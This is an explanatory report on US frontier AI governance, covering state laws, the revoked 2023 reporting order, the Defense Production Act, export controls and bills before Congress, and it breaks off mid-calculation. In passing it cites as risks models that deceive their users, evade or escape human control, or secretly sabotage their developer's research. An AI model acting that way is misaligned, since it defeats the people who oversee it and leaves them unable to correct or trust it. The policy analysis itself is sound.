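# Why the United States Has No Federal Rules for Frontier AI Developers, and What Stands in Their Place

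## What a rule for frontier AI developers is, and where federal law stands

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models, rather than one that only uses or resells them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten. The best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

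As of December 2026, no federal statute or regulation in force places safety duties specifically on frontier AI developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers, and federal agencies publish advice. In September 2026, six companies signed a list of promises, the Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House. None of the bills before Congress is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones on December 4. The binding rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

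The federal government still has some influence over what developers release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Yet in July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a story reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. The White House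 finalized a testing framework in August but did not publish it. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

If the critics are right, a developer may well feel unable to refuse. But there is no published standard for it to meet, and no stated duty that officials could enforce in court. Such pressure can be effective, but it can also stop or change direction without anyone outside the government knowing.

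### What makes a rule binding

A statute is a law that Congress or a state legislature has passed, and it stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under a power that a statute gives it. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a written directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. An order can therefore bind a private company only where a statute gives the president or an agency power over that company. President Biden's 2023 order, which led to a duty to report large training runs, relied on an older statute in this way. President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

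Guidance is advice or technical standards that an agency publishes but companies don't have to follow. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, and breaking it carries no penalty in itself.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal law that sets a "floor" allows stricter state rules, while one that sets a "ceiling" overrides them. Much of the argument in Washington is about which of the two a federal AI law should set, because a weak law with a ceiling could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

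### Uses, models and companies

Much American law on risky products depends on the sector in which people use them. A bank that uses software to decide on loans must follow lending law, and the maker of a diagnostic tool must follow medical-device law. A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because the same model can assess a loan application and summarize a patient's scan, and its developer may be neither a lender nor a device maker. Some of the risks also arise before anyone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that learns during training to deceive people. Its users, who might be the people it deceives, could hardly detect the trait, let alone remove it.

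Lawmakers can regulate the use of AI, the model or the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate use-based regulation with HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that did not pass. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system's decision could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking or healthcare. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. A narrower bill would avoid such absurd cases but would still not address the deceptive model.

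Model-based regulation imposes duties based on a model's technical properties. The main American attempt was California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

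Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation, in which a company's characteristics trigger the duties. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper.) They argue in part that rules about models miss some dangers that come from how a developer operates. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to catch such problems.

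They also compare banks with drug companies. A drug maker's actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous after it ships, so it makes sense for regulators to approve drugs one at a time. A financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank's processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. In their view, frontier AI looks more like banking because developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding new ways to subvert them.

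Regulating the company also has a practical advantage. A law that requires a disclosure for every new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers fine-tune old models, combine them and wrap them in other software. A law aimed at the company can require regular reports on any dangerous capabilities the company has found in any of its systems.

The main objection is that such a law covers too little. If the ability to help someone make a biological weapon spreads to models well behind the frontier, a $1 billion spending threshold will miss many of the companies that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and write that they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest. They reply that the leading companies would still pose risks of their own that somebody needs to examine. That seems right, but it makes entity-based regulation only one part of a policy on dangerous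 AI. They worry less about companies splitting their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Banking and labor law already have tests for common control, and so few firms are at the frontier that such splitting would be obvious.

### The training-compute threshold

In practice, drafters often identify the company by way of its models, and the models by way of training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual legal line is 10^26 operations. A common approximation is

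training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameter should change. If a model activates only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

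Take a model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

It falls above the line. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens falls below it, at about a third of the threshold:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Its developer would have to train it on nearly 42 trillion tokens to bring it within the law.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the standard reasons for using compute as the measure. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability. Regulators can measure and verify it fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs.

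Compute is still a crude proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research shows catastrophic risk beginning at 10^26; supporters of SB 1047 chose that number to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. As computation gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will cross the threshold, while some very capable ones may stay under it. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models improve when they get more computing time per question, which the threshold does not count. One estimate puts o1-mini at 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it could be wrong. By the formula above, a model of that size would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens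 to reach 10^26.

The formula describes one pass through the training data, but developers also train on text generated by other models, restart failed runs, and later refine models with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. By 2025, industry observers estimated that reinforcement learning took 10 to 20 percent of the computation, up from around 1 percent. A statute has to specify which of these operations count, and two states could choose differently.

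One alternative is to define a frontier model by what it can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage developers from looking for dangerous capabilities, because finding one would subject them to the law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes a middle course. It would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model at 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually move to a definition based on capabilities. Government examiners would also test the models, which partly answers the objection, but only for companies the law already covers. A company just below the threshold would still have a reason to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities.

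### What a rule might require

Proposals for frontier rules draw on a fairly stable stock of duties:

- The developer publishes a safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches set danger levels. ARI's version would have to address weapons such as biological and chemical ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.
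- Someone outside the company tests its models and inspects its practices.
- The company reports serious safety incidents to a public authority.
- The law protects employees who disclose violations.
- Officials can order the company to correct a problem, or to halt a release. Under ARI's plan an emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

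How much these duties achieve depends heavily on the details. Outside examiners can check whether a company follows its own framework, or whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could pass the first test every year. ARI complains that existing state laws require developers to publish frameworks without guaranteeing that the frameworks are adequate. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not endorse particular duties, describe a range from disclosure alone to something like nuclear regulation, where operators need a license for each site and inspections are continuous. A requirement to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board would fall in between.

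Five questions let us compare arrangements as different as a state statute and a promise signed at the White House: whom the arrangement binds, what they must do, who checks, what happens after a breach, and who can undo the arrangement. On the last question, for example, a company can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes, but repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature.

### The change of name to "Super Intelligence"

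The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability, but the order uses the term for all AI. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the order, it defines Super Intelligence by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence.

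The order binds federal agencies and does not change developers' duties. The day after the signing, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey advised in *AI by any other name* that existing legal definitions also stay the same for now. The president's science adviser had until November 28 to propose a new statutory definition, but only Congress could enact it, and a definition alone would not impose duties on anyone.

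The new name has spread unevenly. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives CAISI's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but Hashim and colleagues were still writing "CAISI" in December. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still saying "AI" that month.

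## Federal frontier AI requirements of 2023 to 2025 and their withdrawal

The federal government has imposed one duty aimed specifically at frontier developers, and it lasted about a year. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI. One section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies building very large models to report their activities to the government. It did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, or to make their models safer.

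The order's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the Act lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other work and offer loans and subsidies for defense production. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. Section 705, a less well-known part of the Act, lets the government demand information from industry, and Commerce relied on it for the AI reports.

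### What developers had to report

The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, covered companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that did well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

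That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. Until Commerce set technical conditions of its own, the duty therefore applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the line was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
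- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not require these tests, so a company that had not tested for a danger had nothing to report about it. Government testing was optional too. In AGORA's text of the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), President Biden directed the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, to lead "voluntary" testing of frontier models before release.

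Owners of large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they trained models themselves. The line was a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed it would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs are slower because chips never reach their theoretical maximum speed. Still, the reports would have shown officials where someone could train a frontier model, even before anyone announced plans to train one.

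Commerce had 90 days to start collecting information. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Under section 705, anyone who willfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, though the prison term might deter an executive. The Act also keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense, so the public could not judge what the survey had found.

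### The proposed rule of September 2024

To get regular reports rather than one-time survey replies, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. It would have required a quarterly notice from anyone carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planning one within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15.

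BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped training such models would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing. The questions had to cover the three subjects in the order. BIS also added a catch-all for other information about safety and reliability, or about risks to national security, which would have let it ask about dangers the order's drafters had not thought of.

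BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The draft also defined training to include every process by which a model learns from data, from initial training on text to later reinforcement learning. But the threshold applied to a single "training run" above 10^26 operations, and the draft did not specify whether a developer had to add up successive runs on the same model. A company that trained a model in several stages might have argued that no stage exceeded the threshold.

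The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November, and Commerce never issued a final version.

### The revocation of January 20, 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office. It was one of many Biden-era orders revoked by section 2 of Executive Order 14148, where it is item (ggg), according to a note to the US Code on the legal database CounselStack. Three days later Trump signed a new AI order, Executive Order 14179, and the White House said in a fact sheet that Biden's order had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements on companies and would stifle innovation. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration again argued that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory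 regime" and that AI was too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

"Onerous" seems too strong a word for the reporting duty itself, at 333 hours a year. The better argument is that the duty "foreshadowed" something larger. Once officials have a list of frontier developers, a compute threshold and a file of test results, they have much of what they would need for a licensing system, which the administration did not want.

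The instruction to collect reports, the interim thresholds, and the policy behind the proposed rule all ended with the order. Under the order, Commerce also had to propose a rule under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That instruction lapsed too.

The government still has the power to demand information. It comes from the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 executive order had already delegated it to the Commerce Department. The same bureau still surveys other industries; in November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturing organizations about obstacles to 3D printing for defense. The administration could send frontier developers a new survey, but it has instead asked them to cooperate. The Congressional Research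 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June 2026 order on model testing gives agencies some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, but it leaves developers free to decline.

A president can revoke an executive order without giving reasons or consulting anyone. Had Commerce finished its rule in time, the new administration would ordinarily have had to publish a proposal to repeal it and take comments. Companies would formally have had to keep filing reports in the meantime. The fate of another Biden rule suggests that this process protects rules less than it appears to.

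### The export rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export regulation usually known as the AI diffusion rule. Most of it concerned how many advanced chips different countries could buy. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) on the list of controlled technology for the first time.

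The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a license from BIS to send the weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or a group of close allies. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model less capable than the best open one, because restricting it would achieve little when a better model was free to download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

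The rule would have changed little in most developers' daily work because, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use a model over the internet. It would have mattered when a developer wanted to run its model in a foreign data center or give a copy to a foreign partner. The rule did not require safety tests, and a developer could have kept selling a dangerous model at home and abroad as long as the weights stayed in the United States.

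Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Unlike the reporting rule, the diffusion rule had become a published regulation, which is harder to revoke than an executive order. It still had no practical effect once Commerce decided not to enforce it.

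### Is the Defense Production Act still in force?

An agency's ability to impose reporting rules on frontier developers today without a new statute depends first on whether the old statute is still in force. As of December 5, 2026, it was, but it was due to expire in six days.

Congress has always given the Act an expiry date and has renewed it many times, recently for short periods. The Act expired on September 30, 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) records that Congress did not revive it until November, when it extended the Act to January 30, 2026. A defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026. The latest extension is in a stopgap funding law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that both chambers passed the law by wide margins and the president signed it in early September. An August 2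 draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date to December 11.

*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the few provisions of the Act that never expire, and Section 705 is not among them. If Congress misses the deadline, Commerce will lose the power it used for the 2024 survey until lawmakers restore it. Another stopgap seems likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds as expecting one that runs until February or March, but Congress had not passed it by the end of November. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it still had no Senate counterpart in August.

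### Does the Act reach frontier AI?

Section 705 is broadly worded. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and take sworn testimony, as he finds "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. It expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

In the proposed rule, Commerce justified using this power by arguing that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that frontier models could make their products much better. It said the government therefore needs to know who is building such models and whether defense suppliers will be able to get them. Commerce said the government also needs test results and details of security, because the armed forces can't rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy could disable. Finally,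 it said the government needs to know about dangerous capabilities so it can prepare, because adversaries may use models to develop weapons.

Most of this resembles an ordinary industrial survey, but the last step goes further. A test of whether a chatbot can help an amateur make a pathogen is mainly about public safety, and it would matter just as much if no defense supplier ever used the chatbot. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general economic tool through an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". His argument is about the Act as a whole, not AI reports. Commerce can answer that Congress wrote "homeland security" into the Act's definition of national defense, and that keeping terrorists from getting biological weapons fits that phrase comfortably.

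Two Supreme Court decisions make any such reading of an old law riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court considered whether the Environmental Protection Agency could use the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal toward gas and renewables. It held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, and that a vague or little-used clause is not enough. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what such a statute means.

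How much the major questions doctrine threatens a reporting rule depends on whether a court focuses on the rule's burden or its subject. The burden is small, since at most 15 rich companies would have to file paperwork, and is unlikely to transform the economy. But a court could also object that an agency is using a Korean War statute to oversee a technology that Congress has debated for years without passing a frontier law. *Loper Bright* may threaten the rule less than one would expect, because the Court accepted that Congress can deliberately give an agency discretion and cited the word "appropriate", which Section 705 uses, as an example of how it does so. Judges would still decide whether a given reporting question was sufficiently related to the defense industry.

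No court ruled on the 2024 survey before the executive order behind it was revoked. Commerce seems to have the stronger position on requiring reports about training runs, security and tests already carried out, but its position seems weaker the further its questions move from defense. Section 705 is a power to gather information, and a court would be very unlikely to read it as a power to require safety measures or forbid a release.

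The government can also use export law, as Commerce did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the legal framework for that order is at least "facially plausible". But he doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, and he argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set the standards and the procedure. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* accuses the government of stretching the statute "far beyond its scope". Part of that criticism concerns rules for weapons exports, but Rozenshtein and Just Security both think Commerce most likely relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers civilian technology with military uses.

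## What the bills before Congress would require

With a law on frontier AI, the government would not have to stretch the Defense Production Act or export law to cover it, and members of both parties have drafted several bills. The bills differ mainly on whether officials could stop a release, who would test the models, and what would happen to state laws. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of them. Bills that haven't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

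### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and much of it dealt with jobs, education and research. The frontier part applied mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They would have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check whether the framework was good enough and whether they were following it.

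The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists the other main duties. Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. An employee fired for reporting a violation could have been reinstated with double back pay. The draft would also have written CAISI into law, authorized $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and put it in charge of licensing the verifiers. CAISI now exists at the Commerce Department's discretion, so a statute would make it much harder to close. The House Science Committee (2026) drafted a separate text that month to create a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department.

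In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws that specifically target the development of AI models. This preemption and the draft's transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier part into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, and introduced it with two Republicans and two Democrats on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the same day: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

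- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
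- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

The count of 10^26 operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles a question that Commerce's 2024 proposal left open. A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier, so a secretive laboratory that had spent $12 billion and earned $40 million would fall into the lowest one. It would not have to write a framework or let in an auditor. If it kept its models for its own use, it would not have to publish reports on them either. Officials could not fix this by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them.

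The duties all concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover gradual harms such as mass job losses.

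The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model in an emergency, a power the June summary does not mention. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the whistleblower protections are gone, though members of the public, including employees, could still report incidents. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill no longer mentions CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would take over its role. The bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions and authorizes no money for it beyond registration fees, but the Under Secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days. That looks like a serious weakness, since the verifiers can't start work until someone licenses them.

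The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, called the bill's June draft the best attempt so far but argued that Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The July version made changes of both kinds, and the institute's Charlie Bullock then called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

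On November 19, Trahan proposed revising the bill so that federal law would set minimum requirements that states could exceed, instead of preventing states from adopting stricter rules. The government would assign independent evaluators to developers, and officials could issue corrective orders. An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department would carry out this work.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have a separate bipartisan plan, the SAFE AI Act, which so far exists as an outline.

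### Proposals in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July. It would give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill has no compute threshold and covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would work out how to test models for this ability.

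The phrase "could be modified" is very broad, because someone with enough money could turn many fairly ordinary open models into more dangerous ones. The Board's tests would therefore largely determine which models the law covers. The bill does let a company contest whether it has to register a model. Warner's AI Safety Board bill would call for access 45 days before release and incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases.

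The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models would have to take part in a federal evaluation program and hand over code, training data or weights on request. No one could deploy such a model without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The department would also recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. Senator John Kennedy's AI Kill Switch bill, as its name suggests, concerns the ability to shut down AI systems.

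As of September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would go further by letting the government block the release of models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The negotiators were John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. They had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

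Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, later released her own framework on catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that on the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who enforces it | Penalty | Effect on state law |
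|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Framework, model reports, licensed audits, incident reports in 15 days | US and state attorneys general; CAISI licenses verifiers | Up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws targeting AI model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | As above, with incident reports in 72 hours; licensed verifiers for the top tier only | US and state attorneys general; Commerce Secretary in emergencies | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Permanently overrides state duties on three subjects; Trahan's November revisions would set a floor |
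| Secure A.I. Development Act (Warner, July 2026) | Providers of models with dangerous capabilities | NSA access 21 days before release; registration | US Attorney General | At least $100,000 a day | No override in the testing provisions |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations | Join federal testing; hand over materials on request | Department of Energy runs the program | At least $1 million a day; no deployment without compliance | No override |
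| Senate draft (reported September 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care | Federal government, with powers still under negotiation | Government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws |

### One model under two bills

A hypothetical company has earned $8 billion and spent $15 billion on AI over the past three years. It trains a new model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The company plans to release the model on June 1.

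If the FRONTIER Act had been in force for a few years, the company would already be on the Commerce Department's register, have a published framework and have hired a verifier. It wouldn't need to file anything to begin training. Every three months it would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The verifier could ask for access to records, staff and systems at any time, and would have to deliver a report at least every six months.

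If the verifier reports on March 1 that the company's safeguards against biological weapons are too weak, the company has until March 15 to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including that opinion.

The bill sets penalties for refusing access or failing to file these documents, but no specific penalty for rejecting the advice of a verifier who still thinks the safeguards are too weak. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, though the phrase could also refer to correcting the verifiers. The corrective orders in Trahan's November revisions seem to address the gap more directly.

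On June 1, the company publishes its report on the model and releases the model. It doesn't need permission, and the verifier can't veto the release. But if the verifier concludes that the model poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, without warning if the danger leaves no time for it. The company has 10 days from the order to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

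Courts can't review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. That is a long time in this industry, and much longer than the 72 hours in ARI's proposal. But a judge who suspended the order too early might not be able to undo the harm, especially if the company then published the model's weights.

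Warner's July bill would require nothing of the same company while it trained the model. By May 11, the company would have to give the NSA the model's weights and the software needed to run it. It would also have to register the model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) before release. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could try the model in a secure test environment to see what it might do to their systems. The NSA would then send the company security guidance, but the company would not have to follow it. The company could release the model on June 1 even if the tests had found serious problems.

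If the company had released the model without first giving it to the NSA, NIST would notify the Attorney General, who would give the company seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. If the company didn't comply, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for every day the model was available without the NSA's guidance, or $36.5 million over a year. Warner's bill would not require a company to withdraw a model it had shared, even if the model was dangerous.

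Each bill covers risks the other misses. Under Warner's bill, the NSA would see a model before the public did, and its staff know about secret threats that a private verifier might never hear of. The FRONTIER Act does not guarantee that anyone outside the company will test a particular model before release, because the verifier assesses the company as a whole and chooses its own schedule. But the verifier must also look at models the company uses only internally. Warner's 21-day period is tied to public release, so a model that is never released could stay outside the law indefinitely, even if it were secretly sabotaging its developer's research.

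### Disclosure or approval

Most of these bills rely on disclosure. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill forbids deployment without compliance, as a licensing law would, but developers comply by taking part in the tests and handing over materials, and the bill sets no passing grade. Of the proposals with known terms, the Senate draft comes closest to requiring government approval, though even under that draft a company could apparently release a model unless the government stepped in.

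The FRONTIER Act does contain a safety standard. Verifiers must judge whether a company has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected loss is

0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

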